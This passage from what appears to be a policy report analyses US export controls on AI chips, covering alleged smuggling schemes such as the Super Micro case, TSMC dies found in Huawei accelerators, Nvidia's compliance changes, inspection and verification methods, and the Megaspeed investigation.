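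Morrison Foerster argues that many of the alleged smuggling schemes showed the kinds of red flags described in the guidance. The complaint against ALX Solutions, the El Monte company, is the best example. Its founders set it up 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips. ALX allegedly declared controlled chips as EAR99, the classification for goods not on the control list. It named freight forwarders as the final recipients and sold to companies with no apparent history of using such hardware. A Chinese company that received none of the goods paid ALX about $1 million.

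ALX's supplier could have seen little on that long list beyond ALX's founding date. The KYC guidance works well when an honest exporter is checking a dishonest customer, but if the allegations are right, the dishonest party here was the exporter, ALX.

### Conditions on Chinese buyers of the H200

Under the January 2026 policy, BIS reviews an application for a licence to sell H200s to China case by case only if the applicant certifies, among other things, that the chips are not for military or weapons uses and that nobody on the Entity List will take part in the deal or have remote access to the chips. The applicant must also describe the buyer's physical security and explain to BIS how the buyer checks its own customers.

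Some of the conditions also cover the buyer's own users. If the buyer rents out computing, the applicant must list any intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. It must also verify that the buyer will not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to users not listed in the application, unless BIS agrees. An H200 applicant must ask questions like these every time, while an ordinary seller can wait for a red flag.

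The answers still come mostly from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, which leaves open how much checking it will do. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. That estimate covers filling in forms, and testing what a Chinese cloud company says about its customers would take far longer.

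### Does knowledge run out along the chain?

Outside licensed sales of this kind, the law leaves most checking to each seller. Erich Grunewald, who has written about chip smuggling for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has made an argument against relying on this:

1. Each seller checks only its direct customer.
2. A seller's liability depends on what it knows.
3. With each resale, the earlier sellers know less about who will use the chip.
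4. So every American sale can comply with the law while chips still reach China.

If the three premises hold, the conclusion follows, and there is a limit to what BIS can achieve by pressing American sellers to obey the current rules. Each premise is partly true.

Sellers sometimes look past their direct customer, as the chipmaker did when it tried to find English's supposed end user in Thailand. Suppliers can also ask distributors to report where their stock went. But English's order was unusually large, and no seller will check as carefully on every university that buys two servers. The premise that sellers look no further than their direct customer fairly describes small sales, and a resale chain can consist entirely of small sales.

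BIS does not have to prove that an exporter knew anything to fine it for shipping without a required licence, as the table shows, so the claim about liability is too simple. The claim is much closer to the truth for a company that sells to another American firm, or one that lawfully exports to a foreign reseller and hears no more about the chips. Knowledge now matters less on some of the most important routes because BIS's November 2026 rule ties the licence requirement to the destination. An exporter that ships to one of the rule's five high-risk countries without a licence or a valid exception is liable, whatever it knew about the user.

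A seller in California knows less about a customer's customer in Penang than the local reseller does, but Nvidia can compare all the chips it has sold into a country with the data centres there, which no local reseller can do. A supplier can also see when a new company with no assets wants thousands of H200s. BIS can warn sellers too. Its July 2024 guidance describes several kinds of letter that it sends to companies, including some that name a customer as a diversion risk, and a seller that has received one of those can hardly say it saw no red flag.

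Usually only the last seller in a chain meets the real buyer. If that seller is in on the scheme, the others see a respectable reseller placing a normal order, and their combined chance of spotting the buyer may be close to zero. A longer chain could be safer if each seller had an independent chance of spotting a bad buyer. For example, if three honest sellers handled a server in turn and each had a 30 per cent chance, at least one would spot the buyer about 66 per cent of the time.

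The risk of being cut off by a supplier probably gives a distributor that has sold servers for twenty years, and wants to keep selling them, a strong reason to follow the rules. It is less of a deterrent to a company like Hao Global, which had almost no assets and could make its money on a few orders. The threat also depends on suppliers discovering violations, and in the reseller cases outsiders often discovered them first.

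Foreign resellers are liable too, and BIS sometimes punishes them. Morrison Foerster notes that in January 2026 a European company settled with BIS for $1.5 million after its Chinese subsidiary transferred chipmaking items within China to a factory on the Entity List. A company with offices in several countries and American suppliers has good reason to pay such a penalty, but a two-person firm in Hanoi can close and reopen under another name instead of paying.

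When a chip reaches a barred user, someone in the chain has nearly always broken American law, but that party is often small, foreign and hard to reach. The large American companies that BIS can easily punish may have done nothing illegal. Grunewald shows that this can happen, but not how often. In four of the five reseller cases, an American firm or its owner allegedly took part in the scheme, so if the allegations are true, the American side of those chains was not lawful. Some reformers want to make the large companies legally responsible for resale, which would directly change the second premise.

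### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

The argument is harder to apply to a chip factory. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC says it stopped supplying the company in September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found silicon made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

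Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, put the number at nearly three million. Only a few of the smuggling allegations involve even a hundredth as many chips. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

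TSMC's defence resembles Grunewald's premises. A contract manufacturer makes the chips its customers design and, as TSMC has told its investors, can see little of how they use them. If Sophgo was fronting for Huawei, TSMC checked Sophgo, its direct customer, when the real customer was Huawei.

But TSMC had better information than a server builder has about a reseller. It held the design files and could see that the die was large, advanced and suited to AI. It had also made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei before the ban, so it could compare the two designs. Its customer was openly Chinese, and a chip as fast as the Ascend 910B falls under the 3A090.a entry, so it needs a licence for any customer in China, Huawei or not. Heim told Reuters that TSMC should not have been making a chip with that design for a company based in China.

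TSMC may well have been unable to find out that Huawei was the real buyer, but it didn't need to know this to recognise the problem. It needed a reliable figure for the finished chip's performance. A factory normally gets that figure from the designer, and a dishonest designer can understate it. In this respect the case supports Grunewald, because the performance figure came from the party with the most reason to lie.

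BIS responded in January 2025 with its foundry due diligence rule, under which a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The factory can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if a trusted factory or packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful accelerator. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS narrowed those options in November 2026 for designers it has not approved or authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

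This approach suits chipmaking because there are few factories and a packaging company can count a chip's transistors. Resellers have no similar test, since inspecting a server doesn't reveal who will own it next year. The closest equivalent would be to presume that a buyer is diverting chips until it proves otherwise, which would require thousands of honest buyers to prove their innocence.

### Nvidia's own checks

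Nvidia seldom sells to the final user, but it has more information about the whole trade than any reseller and more power over its partners. It defended its record for most of 2026, and in March it praised its own due diligence in English's case. By the start of October, US officials were openly less satisfied. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that they had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling.

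Jensen Huang had recently returned as Nvidia's chief executive (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*) when he gave the company's fullest reply to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But in his view, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting" them to China or would do so.

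Huang's statement is narrower than the legal test. Under the EAR, a seller can have knowledge of diversion without believing that a customer is diverting chips, if it was aware of a high probability and chose not to find out. So even if the statement is accurate, it doesn't settle whether Nvidia met the standard.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Mollman reported that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Huang told senators that Megaspeed seemingly "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", but also said he had not believed it was diverting chips. Both statements can be true, because BIS tells sellers in its guidance to stop when they can't explain a red flag, even if they don't think the customer is guilty. The harder question is what Nvidia knew before June 2025, when it was still selling to Megaspeed.

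Senators also asked about Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He denied giving her confidential information or believing she was a spy. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026). The relationship matters for export law mainly because a chief executive's knowledge can count as the company's, so investigators may ask what Jensen Huang learned about Megaspeed through it.

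The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military, with the Commerce Department's approval (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). If the committee is right, the government's own vetting failed too, and better checks by distributors would not have stopped those sales.

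Nvidia changed its compliance arrangements shortly before the hearings. On 17 November it announced a board committee of three directors, advised by outside experts, to oversee national security and export controls. On 30 November it added a chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. Dille's report that day said Huang was about to testify. The timing suggests that political pressure had a lot to do with the changes, though they may still work.

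*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. This is the most practical change, but the software covers only a little over 100,000 data-centre chips so far, far fewer than the 879,000 in the House committee's accusation alone. Nvidia also said that it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery and apply BIS's new remote access rules worldwide.

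The compulsory tool will affect some resellers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that opened a hub in Malaysia in 2026. But the requirement covers only foreign companies that rent out chips. It would not have applied to Earthmade and Hao Global, which were American resellers, and their supposed customers abroad would not have run any software if they existed only on paper.

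## Checking where the chips are after the sale

Before a sale, a seller relies largely on what the buyer tells it. After delivery, someone can visit the buyer's site and look for the servers. Sellers send auditors, BIS sends officers, and either can inspect a site by video instead. These checks sometimes work. American officers in Singapore, for example, found no trace of the customer that ALX had named on its invoice. But in the largest of the American prosecutions, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with fake servers for inspectors to count, and one of the accused had co-founded the company that sent the auditors.

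### What a check can prove

The simplest check is for an inspector to count the servers on the site and compare the total with the number sold. This is enough to expose an empty building or a customer that doesn't exist, but an inspector who only counts servers can't distinguish a working one from an empty case.

Proving that these are the same servers the seller shipped takes more work. The inspector can compare the serial numbers on servers and accelerators with the seller's list. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS often lacks a suitable list of its own. The agency's records come from licence applications and export filings, so they show the total a buyer has received but not what should be in a particular building today. Labels can also be forged or moved from one machine to another.

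An inspector has to switch a server on to find out whether it works. This also gives better proof of identity, because an advanced AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key and can use it to answer a challenge that a replica could not. But a buyer who says that its data centre isn't finished has a plausible reason to refuse to unpack the server and power it up.

An inspector may find a server working and with the correct serial number, but it could be shipped elsewhere the next day. Showing that it stays in place requires permanent cameras, repeated surprise visits or a signal from the chip itself, such as how long it takes to reply to a computer at a known location.

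### Audits and government checks

A seller's right to inspect a customer's site normally comes from the sales contract. The auditor usually works for the seller, so the auditor's colleagues may lose one of their best customers if the inspection finds a problem.

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check, a pre-licence check while it is deciding on an application and a post-shipment verification after the goods have arrived. Its officers need the host government's consent and the company's cooperation. If BIS can't confirm that a company is genuine, it can add the company to the Unverified List, which bars the company from receiving goods under licence exceptions.

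Before BIS's November 2026 rule, sales of AI chips to Malaysia or Singapore usually didn't require a licence, so there was no application to prompt a pre-licence check. Where the rule now requires a licence, BIS can check the buyer before granting it and make access for inspectors a condition of the licence.

### How many servers to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every machine. Suppose that 30 per cent of the servers at a large site are missing or fake. An inspector picks 10 serial numbers at random from the seller's list and asks to see those machines. Each pick has a 0.7 chance of being genuine, so the chance of finding at least one problem is:

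1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

Picking ten servers to check is therefore enough to expose the fraud about 97 per cent of the time. But if only 5 per cent of the servers were gone, ten picks would reveal it about 40 per cent of the time, and the inspector would need 59 picks to reach 95 per cent.

The calculation assumes that an honest inspector chooses the sample. The chance of finding a problem can fall to zero if the buyer chooses which ten servers to show or if the inspector is complicit.

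It also assumes that the inspector can recognise a fake. If the inspector notices only half of the bad servers picked, ten picks would catch at least one about 80 per cent of the time (1 − 0.85^10). If the forged labels are good enough to fool the inspector every time, checking more labels won't help.

### The Super Micro case

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw founded Super Micro in 1993 with Charles Liang, its chief executive, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. By 2024 Liaw was a board member and senior vice president. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged him along with Steven Chang, a manager at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, and Willy Sun, an outside broker they called a "fixer".

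*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

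Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Liaw had allegedly been hurrying the orders since January because new export restrictions, presumably those of the AI diffusion rule, were due on 13 May. He wrote to a Company-1 executive, "Let us run fast before May 13!", according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*.

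Super Micro had a compliance programme that it had set up during an earlier case. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how the compliance team became suspicious of Company-1 and, as its orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases so that Company-1 appeared to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. Such documents can fool a seller that asks about a customer's floor space, as BIS recommends, unless the seller also contacts the landlord.

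The compliance team started its first audit in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Super Micro employee to carry it out.

A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers were in China by then, and the group filled the buyer's warehouses with non-working replicas. Sun expected to need about 100 people, forklift drivers and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. The audit recorded 2,107 servers in three warehouses, but Super Micro's auditor was allegedly off site during the inspection, at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. When Sun reported the result, Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and placed more orders within days.

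Even a genuine count of 2,107 servers should have raised questions, because $2.5 billion would buy nearly 9,000 at $280,000 each, the price in one of Earthmade's orders, and 5,000 even at $500,000 each. Company-1 may have placed some of its orders after August, and the auditors may have been checking only some of the earlier ones, so the gap alone proves nothing. It was also strange for a company to keep thousands of expensive servers in warehouses instead of earning money from them. But delays in building data centres are common, and the false leases may have made this look like such a delay.

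BIS sent its own inspector on 19 December 2025. The day before, a surveillance camera allegedly recorded Sun and others preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them. During the inspection, Sun allegedly called himself Michael, claimed to work for the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

It is unclear whether the officer believed him. Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, and announced charges three months later. Liang (2026), in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, wrote that the schemes had deceived "both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". That suggests the government check failed too, at least at first, but Liang had an interest in making the deception seem hard to spot.

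### What the defendants have admitted

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to Freifeld. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists the four conspiracies he admitted: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment contained all of these charges except obstruction. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which may be the date of a later document. Under the agreement, Sun must testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York until his sentencing in September 2027.

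Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro is not a defendant.

| Claim | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sun conspired to smuggle servers to China | Sun admits it |
| Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went to China in spring 2025 | Prosecutors allege it |
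| Liaw directed the scheme | Prosecutors allege it; Liaw denies the charges |
| Chang arranged a friendly auditor and helped produce false leases | Prosecutors allege it; Chang remains at large |
| The servers counted in August 2025 were dummies | Prosecutors allege it and have published photographs |
| Sun prepared dummies for the BIS inspection | Prosecutors allege it and have published surveillance images |
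| Super Micro's current senior managers did not know | The company's board inquiry found no evidence that they did |

Sun's plea doesn't prove the charges against Liaw, though his testimony could matter a great deal. As of August, Liaw's trial was due to start in March 2027. EconoTimes has since reported his next court date as 3 May, so the trial may have been delayed.

The board inquiry in the last row of the table ended in August 2026. Super Micro disclosed few details but dismissed or disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, noted that an earlier internal review, conducted in 2024 while the alleged scheme was under way, had examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of evasion. Company-1 accounted for $99.7 million of Super Micro's sales in fiscal 2024,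 less than 1 per cent of the total, so even a random choice of 11 transactions would probably have missed it. A review that started with the fastest-growing foreign customers would have been much more likely to find it.

### The Taiwan indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia may not sell to China. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the number as eight in its headline, but AP and most other reports give nine. The defendants include two former Super Micro employees and an Nvidia manager. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, the manager's indictment was the first known of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

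Some reports give the manager's surname as Chang and others as Zhang. He is not the Steven Chang of the New York case. Prosecutors called him the "key figure" and said he was responsible for authorising the release of the chips. They are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations.

Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly from Taiwan, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. If each server held the usual eight accelerators, about 590 reached China. That is far fewer than in the New York case, but these were among Nvidia's most advanced chips.

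According to the prosecutors, company staff must visit the customer when an order exceeds eight high-end servers. The Japanese route carried eight, the most a customer could order without a visit, through a company that some of the defendants had set up. The number could be a coincidence. The batches of 50 and 16 were over the limit, so staff should have visited unless the group had split them into smaller orders. AP doesn't report whether anyone did. Some of the defendants allegedly created fake websites and false customer information, which would have helped them pass a paper check and might have helped them pass a careless visit.

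### Missing, deceived and captured checks

Post-sale checks failed for different reasons in these cases, and the remedies differ too. In the Tampa and Earthmade cases, there is no sign that the seller visited the supposed users. Earthmade's suppliers were selling to another American company, so they had little reason to send an auditor to Malaysia. More inspections would help there if the supplier knew which site to inspect.

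Auditors and inspectors went to the warehouses in both the August 2025 audit and the BIS inspection of Super Micro's customer, and the defendants allegedly had fake servers waiting for them. More visits of the same kind would have achieved little. Switching on a few servers would have been much more useful, because if every real server was gone, as prosecutors suggest, a properly conducted test of one machine could have exposed the fraud.

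The late 2024 audit is harder to fix because insiders allegedly controlled it. The same may be true of the Taiwan case, in which the man accused of organising the sales also had authority to release the chips. A better inspection manual doesn't help if a senior salesman can choose the inspector or lift a hold. Either the company has to keep sales staff out of those decisions, or an outsider has to make them. One proposal is for BIS to accredit independent auditors.

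Super Micro's compliance team noticed abnormal orders and stopped shipments, although one person quoted by Fortune (2026) thought it had apparently not detected the scheme. If the indictment is right, the team's weak point was its lack of power over a co-founder who wanted the sales to go ahead. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, called the case a clear failure of industry self-policing (*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*, 2026). FDD's conclusion holds for the company as a whole, which went on supplying Company-1 for months after its own staff had become suspicious.

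### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate several methods that BIS or companies could adopt within about a year to check on chips. Their ratings are broad judgements and don't give detection rates.

| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High | Established | Costs a lot of labour, and the buyer can stage the site |
| Fixed cameras that an inspector watches remotely | Medium | Relatively established | The buyer can fake the video |
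| Live video tour that an inspector directs | Medium | Relatively established | The buyer can fake the video or stage the site |
| Short-notice request to return chosen chips | High | New to export controls | Needs a register of chips and their owners |

Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for on-site visits assumes stricter inspections than those in the Super Micro case. The company sends its inventory, floor plan and the names of its representatives beforehand. Inspectors then check the representatives' credentials, compare a random sample of serial numbers, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. Checking credentials might have exposed "Michael", and testing the equipment should have exposed the dummies.

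Video is cheaper than a visit because nobody has to travel, but the inspector sees only what the camera shows, and AI can now generate a convincing live picture of a data centre. For fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald suggest devices that sign their footage with a built-in cryptographic identity. Each camera would be in view of another so that tampering shows up. In a live tour, a member of the buyer's staff carries the camera while the inspector gives unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. This makes prepared footage useless, but a buyer with a room full of good replicas could still follow most of the instructions, so the inspector would also have to ask for a working server to answer a cryptographic challenge.

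A return request avoids the problem of a staged site. BIS would choose chips at random from a register and tell their owner to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A buyer whose chips were in China would have to find them, persuade the Chinese user to switch off the servers and fly the chips back in time. The buyer could instead send replicas or relabelled chips, so embassy staff would need training and equipment to test what arrived. A flight from southern China to Singapore takes only about four hours, so 48 hours may be too generous for a single chip, though retrieving ten at once, repeatedly, would be much harder.

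Data centres would find this inconvenient, but they already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare chip during the test. The bigger obstacle is that the register doesn't exist. A complete register would have to track chips through foreign resales, which BIS can't do without help from resellers and foreign governments. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting at a few posts in high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

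All these methods start from a site or owner that BIS already knows about. International nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A chip inspector who visits only the addresses on export forms will likewise miss a data centre in China that uses diverted chips. The visits can show that chips are missing, but other investigators have to find out where they went.

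### BIS's inspectors and budget

BIS has very few people for this work. In 2023 a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The agency made about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide that fiscal year, on every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. If a tenth of those checks had concerned AI chips, there would have been about 150 of them.

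Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for 2026 for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 were worth more than two and a half times the agency's budget for that year. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, nearly double the 2026 budget. Avellar and Grunewald expect BIS to still lack resources even if it gets the money, partly because its technology is out of date. They therefore favour methods that exporters or outside auditors can carry out alongside BIS.

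A modest number of visits could still cover much of the trade, because the biggest buyers account for so many of the chips. Company-1 was already Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, so BIS would not have needed hundreds of inspections to reach it. One early visit in which an officer picked ten servers and had them switched on might have been enough. An order of eight servers through a new company in Japan would be much less likely to get a visit, even if BIS doubled its staff several times.

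## When the buyer is a data centre that rents out computing

Many data-centre companies buy accelerators to rent them out. Their customers use them over the internet, often from another country, while the hardware stays at the location given in the export papers. An inspector may therefore find every server in its rack, switched on and with the right serial number, and still not know who is using it.

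BIS has usually treated the data-centre company as the end user, because it receives the chips and keeps them. But a laboratory in Shanghai that rents 5,000 accelerators in Malaysia can train much the same models as one that owns them. The renter's main disadvantage is that the owner can cut off its access, either by choice or under American pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting as a path of least resistance for buyers who can't get the chips themselves.

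### Four arrangements that look alike

A data-centre company in Singapore that orders 1,000 servers might do any of four things with them. The supplier sees the same order in each case, but the law treats the four differently.

| What happens to the chips | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Someone moves them to China | Unlawful without a licence since October 2022, or since November 2023 for the A800 and H800 |
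| A Chinese-owned firm keeps them abroad | Lawful without a licence in most countries until 17 November 2023; needs a licence since then |
| An independent firm keeps them abroad and rents them to Chinese customers | Generally lawful without a licence until 19 November 2026; now needs one above a set amount of computing |
| A front company holds them for someone else | Depends on who the hidden party is and where the chips are; lying in the export papers was always unlawful |

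Renting was lawful because the customer receives results rather than a chip, and BIS did not regard this as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that the EAR did not cover computing capacity sold through a grid or cloud. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

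Chinese companies used this opening early. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, rented access to A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Aivres, a Californian server builder, had sold the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat about 2,300 Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million, and that Indosat planned to rent them to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The arrangement appears to have been lawful, because Indosat was not Chinese and BIS was not then enforcing a general licence requirement for Indonesia.

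BIS had already warned exporters in May 2025 that they might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In the November 2026 rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

A data centre's customer can be hard to distinguish from a hidden owner. Suppose a small Singaporean company buys $500 million worth of servers, and one Chinese customer pays in advance for all the capacity and sends its own engineers to run the site. The Singaporean company owns the servers on paper. But BIS requires a licence for chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China, and a prosecutor could argue that the chips in these servers were. The Singaporean company would reply that it was selling a service.

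### The headquarters test

Until late 2023, a Chinese company could get the chips by opening a data centre in a country where they needed no licence. BIS closed that route on 17 November 2023 with section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. Since then, sellers have needed a licence if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips are going elsewhere.

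As worded, the test applies to companies, not to their individual shareholders. A Singaporean firm whose only shareholder is a Chinese citizen passes if it is actually run from Singapore and has no Chinese parent company. A subsidiary of a Beijing company fails even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore.

In the AI diffusion rule, BIS moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips, those under 3A090.a, from section 744.23 to section 742.6. There it became part of the worldwide licensing system that BIS declined to enforce from May 2025, so an exporter could reasonably wonder whether the test still applied. Oddly, the same doubt did not arise for the weaker 3A090.b chips, because their test had stayed in section 744.23.

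A year later, BIS explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that the headquarters test still applied because it predated the diffusion rule. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, exporters could rely on the non-enforcement policy only if the chips were going somewhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and the recipient had neither its headquarters nor an ultimate parent in any of those countries or Macau.

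BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) takes this to include data centres that may have received chips without a required licence. BIS gave the sellers no similar assurance and referred them to its procedure for disclosing violations. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia may therefore still be using chips that its supplier had no right to sell it.

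### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, the Singapore company that Nvidia cut off in June 2025, could fit any of the four arrangements. C4ADS cites reports by Bloomberg and The New York Times that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, importing $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, a figure that may include orders Nvidia never delivered.

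Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 processors in those imports, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Bloomberg's count is consistent with the imports' $4.6 billion value, which works out to about $34,000 per processor. Earthmade's server prices imply a similar $35,000 per processor if each server held eight.

The gap of 50,000 could have explanations other than smuggling. Nvidia may have counted before the last shipments arrived, or may not have visited every site. Megaspeed may have had some processors in storage or sold some to a company allowed to have them. Customs records can also count a processor twice if it enters Singapore and then Malaysia.

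Checking serial numbers could settle much of this. If more than a third of the processors on Nvidia's sales list were missing, an honest random check of ten would find at least one missing about 99 per cent of the time. BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025, but the American account of the visit doesn't give the result.

C4ADS also examined who owns Megaspeed and found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. That is weak evidence of a violation, because the headquarters test depends on the kind of tie. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company, its suppliers needed licences from 17 November 2023 onwards, even if every chip is still in its rack. A Chinese shareholder alone would not trigger that requirement. If Megaspeed was independent and rented its chips to Chinese companies, that business was probably lawful at the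 time. An inventory of the chips therefore wouldn't be enough to establish whether there was a violation, even if some were missing.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026), says the company told the Associated Press on 15 November 2026 that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation and that Alice Huang, its former chief executive, had left in August 2025. Nvidia said in October 2025 that its own inquiry had given it no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. It also described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud, which is a strange description of a company with even 86,000 processors. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier, and Jensen Huang sounded much less confident in his Senate testimony.

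### The dispute over the American investigation

The Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. After the June check, at which agents interviewed Alice Huang, the Justice Department took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

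The New York Times had described a less orderly process, based largely on unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises that account. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel allegedly emailed BIS officials about the case, saying Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had given permission. The officials declined a meeting and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce allegedly paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

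吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, reads the joint statement as a rebuttal of claims that the investigation had stalled. But Commerce could have paused its work while the Justice Department continued, and the two departments mentioned neither the emails nor a pause. The accounts disagree somewhat about the order of events, but more about whether Nvidia's approach had anything to do with the transfer, and no public evidence settles whether it did.

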